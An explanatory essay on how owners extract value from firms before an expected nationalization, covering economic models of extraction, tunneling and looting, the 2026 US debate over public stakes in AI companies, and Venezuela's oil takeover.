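# How firms take value out before an expected nationalization, and whether AI developers could do the same

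## What owners can do between expecting a takeover and losing control

Nationalization is when a state takes full or partial ownership or control of a private firm, with or without paying for it. Governments have done this to oil fields, mines, railways, banks and power companies. Owners often see it coming months or years ahead, because a party promises it in an election campaign or a minister starts to talk about it. Until an official takes charge of the accounts, the owners still run the firm and may try to get its value out. In 2026 American politicians began to talk about public ownership of the companies that build the most advanced AI, which raises the question of whether their owners could do the same.

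Lawyers treat nationalization as one kind of expropriation, the taking of private property by a state. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses "expropriation" for individual measures and "nationalisation" for large-scale takings under a law or executive act. For a study of firms, nationalization can be defined more simply as the expropriation of a firm or an industry. A state can also expropriate property indirectly, without taking legal title. UNCTAD's *Pink Series Sequel*, a summary by the United Nations trade and development body, defines indirect expropriation as measures that permanently destroy an investment's value or leave its owner unable to manage, use or control it. Neither direct nor indirect expropriation is unlawful in itself. According to UNCTAD's *Assisting States in drafting better investment agreements* (2012), most investment treaties let a state expropriate foreign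 investors if it does so for a public purpose, without discrimination, under due process and with compensation.

Much therefore depends on the compensation share, c, which is the fraction of the value taken that the state pays for or leaves with the old owners. If the state seizes a whole firm and pays nothing, c is 0. If it demands half the shares for free, the old owners keep a claim on half of everything in the firm, so c for the firm as a whole is 0.5. If it takes a free stake of 5 percent, c is 0.95. The compensation share does not measure control, which the state can gain with a block of voting shares even when c is high.

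At the mild end of the range, it is hard to say whether the state has taken anything. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Of that money, $5.7 billion came from grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes American chip factories. Intel consented, but according to Quartz (2026), President Donald Trump said that he told Intel's chief executive to give the country a tenth of the company for free, and that he later wished he had asked for more. A firm that depends on the government for permits and subsidies may not feel able to refuse.

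The waiting period runs from when owners come to expect a takeover to when they lose control. Suppose a family owns a copper mine worth $100 million, including $20 million in the bank. In March, a party that has promised to nationalize the mine takes the lead in the polls. It wins in October, and an official moves into the mine's office the following June, so the waiting period is fifteen months. Suppose also that the new government pays a quarter of whatever value it finds (c = 0.25). If the cash is still in the bank in June, the family gets $5 million for it. If the family paid itself the $20 million in April, it keeps all of it, less tax. The difference, $15 million before tax, is the family's reason to act, and it comes out of what the state would have gained.

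Researchers can't directly observe when owners begin to expect a takeover, so they have to use a public event, such as a poll or a speech, as a proxy. The date when owners lose control is usually on record.

### The forms the behavior takes

The family can dig faster than it otherwise would, take the richest ore first, and stop servicing the pumps and trucks. These steps turn value that the state would have taken over in June into cash now. But the state will also take any cash in the mine's account, so the family still has to move the money out of the company before the takeover.

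The simplest way for owners to take cash out of a firm is a special dividend, a one-time payment to shareholders outside the regular schedule. The firm can also use its cash to buy back its own shares. A dividend pays every shareholder in proportion to their holdings, while a buyback pays only those who sell, leaving the rest with a larger share of a firm that has less cash. A buyback therefore suits a firm whose shareholders disagree about the danger of a takeover.

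Tunneling takes value out of a firm without a payment to shareholders. The family has the mine sell its copper below the market price to a trading company the family also owns in another country, and the profit appears there. Loans, asset sales and licences on easy terms between affiliates (companies under the same ownership or control) have the same effect. Any outside shareholders in the mine lose along with the state, which is one reason tunneling gets owners into legal trouble even when no takeover is expected.

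A mine has little else to move, but a distiller or a drug maker can assign its brands, patents and know-how to an affiliate abroad and then rent them back. An owner can also move the firm's legal seat abroad. The ore stays where it is, but an owner who has become foreign on paper may gain the protection of an investment treaty, which would change c, the share that the state has to pay. Owners can't transfer staff the way they transfer patents, but the family can offer its engineers jobs at an affiliate across the border, and engineers who read about a likely takeover may leave on their own. If most of a firm's worth lies in what its people know, the state could lose more from their departure than from missing cash.

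*Value extraction* is any way of moving value from the firm to its owners, managers or affiliates so that less is left for the state. *Asset stripping* is a harsher form, in which the owners sell, remove or run down the firm's assets for their own gain. Most of these acts also have ordinary motives. Mining companies dig faster when copper prices are high, and family owners pay themselves large dividends after good years or before a tax rise. A payment made during the waiting period is therefore a reason to look further, but not proof that the owners were trying to keep value from the state.

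### Taking value out, and passing the loss to someone else

The family could also sell its shares. This may give the family the same escape, but its effect on the mine is quite different.

If the mine is worth $100 million to its owners when the state leaves it alone and $25 million when the state takes it, a family that thinks a takeover is 60 percent likely values it at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 25, or $55 million, on average. A buyer who thinks a takeover is 20 percent likely values it at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 25, or $85 million. Both therefore expect to gain from a sale at $70 million. The sale shifts the loss from a takeover to the buyer but leaves the mine's cash, trucks and ore in place, so the state would get the same assets in June as it would have without the sale.

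The family therefore profits from selling only if a buyer is less worried about a takeover than they are. If every buyer shares their fear, the price is $55 million and the family gains only certainty. A buyer can be less worried for foolish reasons, but also for good ones, such as friends in the new government, treaty protection, or a fortune so widely spread that losing one mine would hardly matter. Such a buyer may even maintain the pumps that the family would have let rust.

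In a secondary sale, existing holders sell their shares to other investors, and the firm neither pays nor receives money. In a buyback, the firm pays holders for their shares, so value leaves the firm. When a firm issues new shares, investors pay the firm, so it would hold more money when the state took over.

An owner may also decide not to invest, as when the family drops its plan for a new shaft. This may harm the country more than any other response, but it is a separate subject because it removes nothing that was already there. It becomes extraction only if the family then pays out the unspent money. It can be hard to tell a dropped investment from skipped repairs, because a company's accounts may show both as lower spending on plant, even though only the skipped repairs run down the mine.

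### Why the state minds

A government that nationalizes a copper mine wants the revenue, the jobs or the control. If the owners have taken most of the value out while waiting for the takeover, the government gets flooded pits and little other property. It also takes on an owner's obligations, including unpaid bills from suppliers and perhaps a large debt, if the previous owners borrowed against the mine to pay themselves a last dividend.

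A government that suspects asset stripping has reason to cut short the consultation, freeze the accounts and send its official in early. Owners who expect a sudden takeover have reason to start stripping sooner, which gives the government more reason to hurry. A politician who announces a takeover a year ahead gives the owners a year to remove assets, so one who wants the mine intact does better to say little before the decree.

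Owners hold back because the takeover may never happen. The party may lose, or settle for a tax, and a family that has stripped a good mine will then have destroyed the value of its own property. If there is no takeover, paying out spare cash costs the family little, while wrecking the pumps costs it a great deal, so worried owners would probably begin with the cash.

### The American argument of 2026

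No American law provides for nationalizing AI companies or gives the government a stake in the leading ones. There is only a bill, some remarks by the president and a public quarrel.

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take equity stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. He spoke of a partnership with the American public and a meeting with all the big firms. The firms learned of the meeting from his remarks, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pitched a version of the idea to Trump in early 2025. Industry supporters had in mind stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). But *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026)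 noted that no legal mechanism for such stakes existed.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake (Reuters, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. When TIME asked Trump in late September whether he would nationalize the leading AI companies, he said no. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered "I might" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

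Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill on June 18 that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

These proposals give owners very different incentives to take money out of the firm. If the government were going to take a 5 percent stake without paying, owners would save five cents on each dollar they took out beforehand, and the tax on a dividend could easily exceed that. They would save fifty cents ahead of the Sanders bill and the whole dollar ahead of a full seizure without payment. Owners who took Trump's remarks at face value therefore had little reason to extract anything. They would have more reason if they expected a small stake to lead to a large one.

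Some people in the industry had considered outright nationalization before June. In March 2026 Altman speculated in public that the government might nationalize AI companies, though he said he did not know what would happen, and the chief executive of the software firm Palantir warned Silicon Valley that it was inviting nationalization, according to destinyland's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Speculating about a takeover is weaker than expecting one. It is unclear whether the period between expecting a takeover and losing control has begun, or whether any AI developer has moved value because it feared a takeover.

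Advocates give several reasons for public ownership. Sanders argued in his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the public deserves a stake in AI because it rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", and that the public must be able to slow it down. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if executives are right to forecast that their products will wreck livelihoods on a huge scale, they can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and does not belong in the hands of oligarchs.

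*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) starts from the opposite forecast, that the companies may never make money. Models are costly to train and lose their value within months, while open-source and Chinese competitors give away nearly the same thing. If investors give up on the companies, the paper proposes that the government turn their research into national laboratories and run their computing like a public utility. After such a crash, owners would have little share value left to rescue, and the things worth having would be the models, the machines and the staff. The plan is weak on keeping the staff, because Schneier and Sanders prize the companies' talented scientists yet would align pay with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave.

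Opponents are just as mixed. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects to both outright ownership ("hard" nationalization) and equity stakes ("soft") because officials would end up choosing which firms and techniques deserve support, which he thinks competition does better. He prefers broad taxes or general regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned of a fusion of corporations and government that could end in Chinese-style social control. Even a small stake creates a conflict of interest. As Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observed, a 2 percent stake in a company valued at $3 trillion is worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. That incentive conflicts with Sanders's hope that public shareholders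 would slow development. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the left that the technology exists to cheapen labor and that a change of owner would not alter this.

Safety researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examined a national project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. They thought it would limit misuse by terrorists and others, but rated the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of lasting authoritarian rule as high. They also called the present light-touch approach to private developers extremely unsafe, and favored an international halt.

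Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square, a news service, that it would drive AI companies offshore. Their forecast assumes that companies can move what makes them valuable out of the country during the waiting period, before the government takes its shares.

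## Economic models of when taking value out pays

Owners who can move value out of a firm before a takeover may not profit from doing so, because removing it costs something and the takeover may never happen. Economists have studied this trade-off mostly for mines, oil fields and banks.

### The value of a dollar left in the firm

Let p be the chance of a takeover and c, as before, the compensation share. A dollar left in the firm is worth a dollar to its owner if no takeover happens and c if one does, so its expected value is 1 − p(1 − c). A dollar taken out is worth 1 − k, where k is the amount the owner loses to tax, penalties and damage to the business. Extraction pays when k is below p(1 − c).

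Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the state takes over the firm and pays half its value (p = 0.2, c = 0.5). A dollar left in the firm then has an expected value of 90 cents, so removing it is worthwhile only if the cost is below 10 percent. An owner who can remove it for 4 cents gains 6 cents on average, but one who would owe 20 cents in tax does better to leave it. The table gives the threshold for other cases, as a percentage of the sum removed.

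| Chance of a takeover | State takes 5% for free (c = 0.95) | State pays half (c = 0.5) | State pays nothing (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 3% | 30% | 60% |

The savings of five cents before a free 5 percent stake and fifty cents before the Sanders bill apply only if the takeover is certain. If the chance of a takeover is one in five, the expected savings fall to one cent and ten cents.

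The cost k differs from one asset to the next. The family with the copper mine thought a takeover 60 percent likely and expected a quarter of the value in payment, so its threshold is 45 percent. Paying out idle cash at a 20 percent tax costs well below that, but auctioning a pump for $300,000 when it is worth $1 million in the mine would lose 70 percent. The family first takes out the value that costs least to remove and stops when removing another dollar would cost 45 cents. A poll that makes a takeover look more likely raises the threshold and may justify taking out more. A family whose whole fortune is in the mine might go further than the formula implies, because the formula counts only averages and ignores aversion to risk.

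In the formula, c is the share of the last dollar left in the firm that owners get back, which can differ from the share they get back on the firm as a whole. Suppose the new government promises the family $25 million for the mine, whatever condition it is in. That is a quarter of the mine's value, but the family would get nothing extra for cash left in the bank, so c is zero and the threshold rises from 45 to 60 percent. A government that wants owners to leave the cash in place should therefore subtract whatever they removed during the waiting period from the payment, rather than promise a lump sum. Where the law requires the state to pay full value, as the US Constitution does when the government takes private property for public use, c should be close to 1 and owners have little to gain from extraction.

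Money may also earn more inside the firm than outside it. If a dollar left in the firm grows by g over the waiting period, beyond what the owner could earn elsewhere, it is worth (1 + g)(1 − p(1 − c)). Suppose g is 50 percent and extraction costs nothing (k = 0). Taking the dollar out then pays only if 1.5 × (1 − p(1 − c)) is less than 1, so p(1 − c) has to exceed one third. If the state would pay nothing for the firm, the owner has to think a takeover more than 33 percent likely. If the state would pay half, the threshold is 67 percent, and if it would pay two thirds or more, even a certain takeover is not enough. This holds only for money that the firm can put to use, because idle cash grows no faster in a fast-growing company's account than anywhere else.

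### Digging faster

In the one-step model, the takeover either happens or doesn't at a single moment. But mine owners face the danger every year, and can respond each time by choosing how much to dig.

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out when mine owners would sell if they faced no threat of nationalization. Suppose copper costs nothing to extract and the interest rate is 5 percent. An owner can sell a ton today and bank the proceeds, or leave it in the ground and sell it next year. If owners expected the price to rise by less than 5 percent, they would all sell now, and if they expected it to rise by more, they would all wait. They are willing to sell some each year only if the price rises by exactly 5 percent. Hotelling's rule is therefore that the price of an exhaustible resource, net of extraction costs, rises at the rate of interest, r.

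To turn this into tons, let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent, and suppose it is the same at every price. If the price rises at the rate r, sales shrink at the rate εr. Sales that start at R per year and shrink at that rate add up to R/(εr) over all future years. This total must equal the stock in the ground, S, so R = εrS. Each year, the industry extracts a share εr of what remains.

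Ngo Van Long's *Resource Extraction under the Uncertainty about Possible Nationalization* (1975) added the chance that the state takes the resource at an unknown date. In the simplest case, the hazard rate, λ, is constant. The owner now has roughly a λ chance of losing a ton left in the ground for a year, so waiting is worthwhile only if the price rises at r + λ as long as no takeover happens. The hazard rate therefore has the same effect as an equal increase in the interest rate. Sales shrink at ε(r + λ), and by the same calculation as before, the industry extracts the share ε(r + λ) of the remaining stock each year.

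With ε = 1, an interest rate of 5 percent, a hazard rate of 10 percent and no compensation, the share rises from 5 percent to 15 percent. (A hazard rate of 10 percent means an 18 percent chance of a takeover within two years and 63 percent within ten.) An industry with 100 million tons in the ground initially digs at a rate of 15 million tons a year instead of 5 million. If the state still hasn't taken over after ten years, 22 million tons remain, compared with 61 million in an industry under no threat. With so little left, output soon falls below what it would have been without the threat, so a researcher who compared the two industries in the twelfth year would find the threatened one digging more slowly.

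The state therefore takes over less ore. On average, 40 percent is still in the ground when the official arrives, compared with 67 percent if the owners had extracted at the pace they would choose without the threat. Compensation slows extraction. If the state pays a fraction c of the going price for each ton it takes, the share extracted is ε(r + λ(1 − c)), so paying half the price lowers it from 15 to 10 percent.

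A publicly known date has a different effect. If the owners learn that the state will take the mines without payment in exactly ten years, they begin by digging at just under 13 percent, a little slower than under the constant hazard, but they time their sales so that the ore runs out just as the state takes over. When the date is uncertain, some ore is usually left at the takeover.

Van der Ploeg (2017), in *Rapacious Oil Exploration in face of Regime Switches*, considered a milder taking, in which the state starts to tax oil revenue at an unknown date. The owner is a monopolist, and ε has to be above 1. With ε = 2 and the interest and hazard rates used above, the formula gives an extraction rate of 10 percent a year without a threat, 17 percent if the owner expects to lose half the revenue, and 30 percent if the owner expects to lose all of it. The threat of losing half therefore speeds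 up pumping only about a third as much as the threat of losing everything. When the tax arrives, pumping slows and the price jumps, which makes the half the owner keeps more valuable.

In that model, the wait for the tax causes all the waste. A constant tax in place from the start would not change the pace of extraction, because it would take the same share of a barrel whether the owner sold it this year or next. Once the new tax is in place, extraction returns to Hotelling's pace, though from a smaller stock.

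These formulas describe a whole industry, whose sales push down the price. If digging cost nothing, a single threatened mine selling at a world price that rises by 5 percent a year would dig up everything at once. Real mines can't dig that fast because they have a limited number of shafts and trucks.

### When the threat slows production

The state can also seize equipment such as shafts and trucks, which discourages new investment. Suppose an oil well costs $100 million to drill and would earn $12 million a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5 percent, those earnings are worth $240 million, so drilling is profitable. If there is also a 10 percent annual hazard rate of seizure, they are worth only $80 million, and the owner doesn't drill. The threat of seizure therefore leads owners to pump existing wells faster but drill fewer new ones.

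Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, built both effects into one model. The owner in their model loses either the whole project or nothing. If the chance of losing it by next year is π, the owner multiplies next year's value by (1 − π)/(1 + r), which is about 0.86 when π is 10 percent and the discount rate r is 5 percent. They count unexpected export taxes, theft and capricious court rulings as expropriation, along with seizure by the state.

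The two effects arrive at different times. When the threat first rises, the pumps and pipelines are already in place, and the owner pumps faster because oil left in the ground is now worth less to him. In later years the equipment wears out and the owner replaces less of it, so each barrel costs more to produce and output falls. Political danger tends to last for years, so the two effects overlap and an analyst would have trouble separating them. Theory alone doesn't settle which is larger. Bohn and Deacon concluded that a lasting threat slows extraction if the work needs a lot of capital and speeds it up if it needs little. Loggers can clear a forest mostly with labor, so insecure owners should cut trees younger and replant less. Oil needs a large investment before production starts, and in the production records Bohn and Deacon examined, owners who felt less secure tended to pump more slowly.

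The effect on exploration is also uncertain in their model, because a threat lowers the value of both discovered and undiscovered oil. They guessed that it lowers the value of discovered oil more, which would discourage exploration. Van der Ploeg's model gives a firmer answer. Its owner pays for all exploration at the start, and so explores less when the risk or the expected tax is higher. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side can change the terms once the other has invested.

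Owners who cut drilling may be paying out the money they save, so falling output does not show that they are leaving value for the state.

All these models assume that owners can't affect the chance of a takeover. *Resource management under endogenous risk of expropriation* (Rodriguez Acosta, 2018) makes that chance depend on the size of the remaining stock. A government friendly to business may at any moment give way to a hostile one, which seizes the resource only if the remaining stock is worth the political trouble, such as having to overrule a legislature. Small stocks are therefore safe, and an owner with a large one has an extra reason to extract quickly, because the risk ends once the stock is small enough.

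The prospect of reaching safety can speed up extraction considerably. Suppose the owner has a stock of 100 million tons, of which the last 20 million would be safe, the interest and hazard rates are the same as before, and the parameter that corresponds to ε is 2. The owner starts by extracting at a rate of 42 percent of the stock a year, compared with 30 percent if extraction could not bring safety and 10 percent if there were no threat. The owner reaches safety in less than three years, and the rate then falls to 10 percent. A small improvement in legal protection makes the owner extract even faster at first, because it enlarges the stock that the state would leave alone and so brings safety closer. Protection slows extraction from the start only when it is strong enough to cover the whole stock.

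Rodriguez Acosta then made the owner pay in advance for extraction capacity, which gives the owner a second defense. The owner can build more capacity than the resource would otherwise justify, to deplete it quickly, or build too little, so that anyone who seized the field would get oil out slowly and might not think it worth the trouble. Owners underbuild where property rights are fairly strong, because a small shortfall in capacity is enough to deter the state. Where rights are weak, deterring the state would take a ruinous shortfall, so owners overbuild and extract quickly instead. Slow extraction in a moderately risky country could therefore mean that the risk discouraged the owner from investing, as in Bohn and Deacon's model, or that the owner underbuilt to deter seizure, and output figures alone can't show which.

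*Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources* (Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini, 2012) offers another explanation for the mixed evidence. In its model, several firms draw on the same pool, and the state may expel some of them, but no one knows in advance which. Each firm has some reason to wait, because if it is not expelled, it will share the pool with fewer rivals. According to van der Ploeg, whether the threat raises or lowers extraction today then depends on the elasticity of demand.

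### A safe place for the money

Faster digging helps the family only if the state can't also take the proceeds. In a 1994 paper on resource extraction and the role of Swiss bank accounts, Kai Konrad, Trond Olsen and Ronnie Schöb showed that Long's result depends on the owners having somewhere safer than the ground to put their wealth. If every alternative is equally exposed, the owners gain nothing by turning ore into cash faster, so they extract it at the ordinary pace. They also save less and spend more, because spending is the only way left to keep the money from the state.

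In the earlier arithmetic, suppose that money from copper sales also faces a yearly chance μ of seizure. When an owner compares a ton in the ground with its price in the bank, the seizure risks matter only through their difference, so the share extracted becomes ε(r + λ − μ). If the money is in Zurich, μ is zero and the share is 15 percent, as before. If it is in a local bank that the same government threatens to nationalize, μ equals λ and the share falls back to 5 percent. An account abroad would therefore lead owners to extract copper faster.

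This also means that a government can slow mining by controlling the movement of money, without sending anyone to the mine. How much it gains depends on how the owners respond. They may leave the ore in the ground, but they may also spend money they would otherwise have saved, for example on houses and weddings.

### Taking out more than the firm is worth

In the models so far, owners could take out at most what the firm had. George Akerlof and Paul Romer explained in *Looting* (1993) how owners can profit by taking out more than the firm has and letting it collapse. They had in mind the American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, of the 1980s, which took deposits and lent mainly for property. The government insured the deposits, so it would have to pay if a thrift failed.

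Their model has three dates. At the first, the owner puts in some capital, and the thrift takes deposits and buys assets. At the second, the owner can take a dividend of up to M*, a limit that depends on the regulators' accounting rules. At the third, the assets pay out and the thrift settles with its depositors. Let V* be the most that the thrift could truly be worth to an honest owner. The owner runs the thrift properly unless M* is larger than V*, in which case the owner takes M* and lets the thrift default.

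Suppose that a thrift is worth $5 million, but a generous goodwill entry in its books lets the owner take out $8 million. If the owner does, the government makes up the missing $3 million. Suppose also that a hopeless building project would create enough paper profit to allow another $2 million in dividends, then lose $30 million. An owner who planned to stay in business would reject the project, but one who means to default will go ahead, because the owner keeps the $2 million and the government bears the loss. Akerlof and Romer chose the word "looting" because such owners, like looters in a riot, destroy far more than they take. In Texas, some of the buildings financed by such loans were so bad that people bulldozed them.

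Akerlof and Romer deliberately left uncertainty out of their model. Many economists had explained the thrift crisis as gambling, with owners taking wild risks because the government would cover their losses. But a gambler wants the bet to succeed and so takes some care over the loans, whereas many thrifts did not even have borrowers fill in application forms. Such neglect makes sense if the owner has already decided that the firm will fail. It also offers a test for firms under threat of nationalization, since an owner who has given up on the future should neglect anything that pays off only after the takeover.

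Most of the looting that Akerlof and Romer described was illegal, and they extended the model to include fraud. Fraud lets owners take more but adds an expected cost from prosecution and lawsuits. Owners loot when the amount they can take, less that cost, exceeds V*. Large dividends attract regulators, so less visible methods usually pay better. In 1988, for example, the Southmark Corporation gave its thrift subsidiary, San Jacinto Savings and Loan of Houston, a group of companies in exchange for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and the regulators approved the swap. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing.

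In the one-step model, a looter treats the loss of the firm as certain and uncompensated, so he will accept any cost below a dollar for each dollar he takes out. Owners facing nationalization would normally rather keep the firm, but debt can make the two cases alike. Suppose the family borrows $60 million against its mine and pays the money to itself as a dividend. If the state then seizes the mine without payment but honors the mine's debts, the family has saved $60 million and the lender loses nothing. If lenders expect the state to repudiate the debts, they will refuse the loan or charge heavily for it. Because ordinary lenders protect themselves this way, Akerlof and Romer thought looting needed a government behind the debt. In their account of Chile's 1982 financial crisis, foreign lenders charged Chilean banks too little for the risk of bankruptcy because they trusted the government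 to take over the banks' dollar debts.

Tunneling needs no government guarantee, because outside shareholders bear the loss. In *Tunneling* (2000), Simon Johnson, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer gave the standard account of the practice, using a word Czechs had coined for the emptying of their newly privatized companies. They found that courts allowed some tunneling even in rich countries such as France and Italy. Owners have an incentive to tunnel when they control a firm but own only part of it. For a controlling owner with a 40 percent stake, a dollar left in the firm is worth at most 40 cents, while a dollar moved to an affiliate they own outright is worth the full dollar, minus the cost of moving it.

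Tunneling pays for an owner with a fraction α of the shares when k is below 1 − α(1 − p(1 − c)). Without any risk of a takeover, an owner of 40 percent would accept costs of up to 60 percent. A one-in-five chance of a takeover at half price raises that limit to 64 percent. For a sole owner, the same threat raises it from zero to 10 percent. Tunneling by a minority owner during a waiting period is therefore weak evidence that the owner fears nationalization, because the owner had nearly as strong a reason to tunnel before the period began. If a sole owner suddenly starts selling cheaply to an affiliate abroad, that is harder to explain without the threat, unless the affiliate pays less tax.

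### When the state can see what the owners are doing

Secrecy plays no role in most of these models, because nothing the owners do makes a seizure more likely. The table lists each model's assumptions.

| Model | When the owners lose the firm | Does their conduct affect a seizure? | What they get afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step threshold | Once, with chance p | No | The share c |
| Long, simplest case | Unknown date, constant hazard | No | Nothing |
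| Van der Ploeg | A tax begins at an unknown date, constant hazard | No | Revenue after tax |
| Bohn and Deacon | Any year, with a chance that changes over time | No | Nothing |
| Rodriguez Acosta | Unknown date, if a hostile government comes in | Yes: the state sees the stock and leaves small ones alone | Nothing |
| Akerlof and Romer | After the final payout, by the owner's choice | There is no seizure, but fraud risks prosecution | Nothing, but no liability for the debts |
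| Tunneling | No loss needed | There is no seizure, but outside shareholders may sue | Their share of what remains |

In Rodriguez Acosta's model, running down the stock makes a seizure less likely because it leaves less to seize. It may just as well make a seizure more likely, since a government that suspects stripping has reason to hurry and a public scandal makes it politically easier to act. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the government wants. A government that wants revenue may lose interest in an empty mine, while one that wants the copper for its own factories, or wants to punish the owners, may not care that the cash is gone.

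Taking value out can provoke a takeover, and owners can lose more from the added risk than they gain from the extraction. Suppose again that there is a 20 percent chance of a takeover at half price, and that a mine is worth $100 million, including $20 million in cash. Leaving everything in place is worth $90 million to the owners on average. Paying out the cash unnoticed and at no cost raises this to $92 million. But if the payout makes the news and raises the chance of a takeover to 30 percent, the remaining $80 million is worth only $68 million to the owners. Their total is then $88 million, which is less than if they had left the cash in the mine. The loss from a higher takeover risk grows with the value the owners still have in the firm.

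Owners in this position will pay to take cash out secretly. If a loan to an affiliate would do this at a cost of $1 million, they end up with $91 million, which is more than they would have if they did nothing or declared a dividend. Researchers who study takeovers should therefore expect dividend records to understate how much owners took out, because the owners with the most to lose have the most reason to use a route that requires no announcement.

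When the danger is greater, owners may do best to take value out quickly. Suppose a takeover is 60 percent likely and the state will pay nothing. Owners who do nothing keep $40 million on average. If they pay a public dividend of $20 million and this raises the chance of a takeover to 90 percent, they keep $28 million on average. But if they can get $60 million out in a single week, losing a fifth of it in the rush, they keep $48 million even if the seizure then becomes certain. The modest public payout is the worst of the three choices because it provokes the state and leaves most of the mine for it to take. Owners may therefore do nothing visible for months and then move everything they can within days, and a government that mistakes their inaction for good faith could respond too late.

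When an industry has several owners, one family's payout can raise the risk of a takeover for all of them. Suppose that ten families each own a mine like the one above, with a 20 percent chance of a takeover at half price, and that each public payout of $20 million raises that chance for the whole industry by one percentage point. A family that pays out alone ends up with $91.6 million on average, instead of $90 million. If all ten pay out, the chance reaches 30 percent and each averages $88 million, but a family that held back while the other nine paid out would average only $85.5 million. Each family therefore does better by paying out, whatever the others do, even though all ten end up with less than if none had paid out.

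Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz described a related trap in the former communist countries, where reformers had hoped that new private owners would demand the rule of law. *After the Big Bang?* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2002) argued that owners who are unsure which legal regime is coming may strip their firms of assets, and that those who do then have an interest in keeping the law weak. Hoff and Stiglitz (2005) added that expecting weak law makes stripping more attractive relative to building a business, and that the result can be bad even for the strippers. People who have stolen assets can't count on full protection if the rule of law arrives, so they have less reason to vote for it.

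Their owners feared that the state was too weak to protect their property, whereas owners who expect nationalization fear a state strong enough to take it. But a family that has taken the value out of its mine also has more to fear from honest auditors than one that has not, so it may try to delay or weaken the government that would send them.

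## Production records from oil fields and forests before an expected taking

In the models, owners who expect to lose an oil field pump its existing wells faster and drill fewer new ones. Oil is a good industry in which to look for both effects, because companies and ministries have counted barrels, wells and workers for most of a century and because governments have often seized oil operations. Between 1970 and 1976, more than 35 countries expropriated operations that had accounted for over 70 percent of world oil production in 1970.

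### Venezuela's long wait

That count comes from *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”* (Çakır Melek, 2014), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. It focuses on Venezuela, where foreign companies had years of warning. Çakır Melek copied figures by hand from the oil ministry's yearbooks to build a record from the 1940s to 1995.

A 1943 law had given the companies stable terms, with profits split evenly between them and the state. In 1958, after a dictatorship fell, the government raised its share to 65 percent by decree. It also announced that it would grant no more concessions, the leases under which companies looked for oil and pumped it. A 1971 law required the companies to hand over their facilities and equipment to the state when their concessions ended, and the ministry began to manage the industry jointly with them. At the end of 1975, the state took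 over the whole industry.

| | 1957 to 1970 | 1970 to 1975 | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil output | Rose | Fell | Kept falling; 45% of the 1970 level in 1985 |
| Output per worker | Rose | Fell | 28% of the 1970 level in 1985 |
| Workers | Fell | Began to rise in 1973 | Rose about 10% a year until 1979 |
| Capital spending | Fell more than 70% from 1958 to 1961, then flat | Flat | Grew more than tenfold by 1982 |
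| Wells drilled in search of new fields | 73 in 1959, 1 in 1970 | Few | 111 in 1985, of which 4 succeeded |

The companies' clearest change was to stop looking for oil. They sharply cut their capital spending in Venezuela while spending elsewhere held steady, and from the early 1960s they pumped more oil each year than they added to reserves.

The rise in output per worker is weak evidence of a rush to pump, because dismissing exploration crews would raise it even if the companies pumped no more oil. Total output grew until 1970 but then began to fall, five years before the handover. If the companies had been rushing to empty the fields, output should have stayed high until 1975. They may have run short of good wells after a decade of little drilling, which is the delayed slowdown that Bohn and Deacon predicted. The ministry also influenced production from 1971, so output in the last years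 before the takeover does not reflect the owners' choices alone.

Foreign experts left as well. In 1957 foreigners made up 12 percent of the workforce and a quarter of its white-collar staff. By the takeover those shares had fallen to 2 percent and 4 percent. Foreigners had held the most important technical and managerial jobs. In 1970 more than 70 percent of them had university degrees, while Venezuelans of the same ages averaged less than three years of schooling. The state hired many more Venezuelans in their place and added to reserves, but output did not recover.

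The number of foreigners in Algeria's oil industry fell even faster, from about 4,600 in 1962 to 1,900 in 1966, the year before the first seizures. But Algeria had just won a war of independence against France, which was reason enough for French engineers to leave. Saudi Arabia's government took over Aramco, the American-owned company that ran the country's oil fields, in stages ending in 1980. It kept the American partners to run the fields, foreigners remained almost half of the workforce, and output rose by 167 percent during the 1970s. Mexico, which had nationalized its oil in 1938, more than quadrupled its output in the same decade. State ownership alone therefore does not explain Venezuela's decline.

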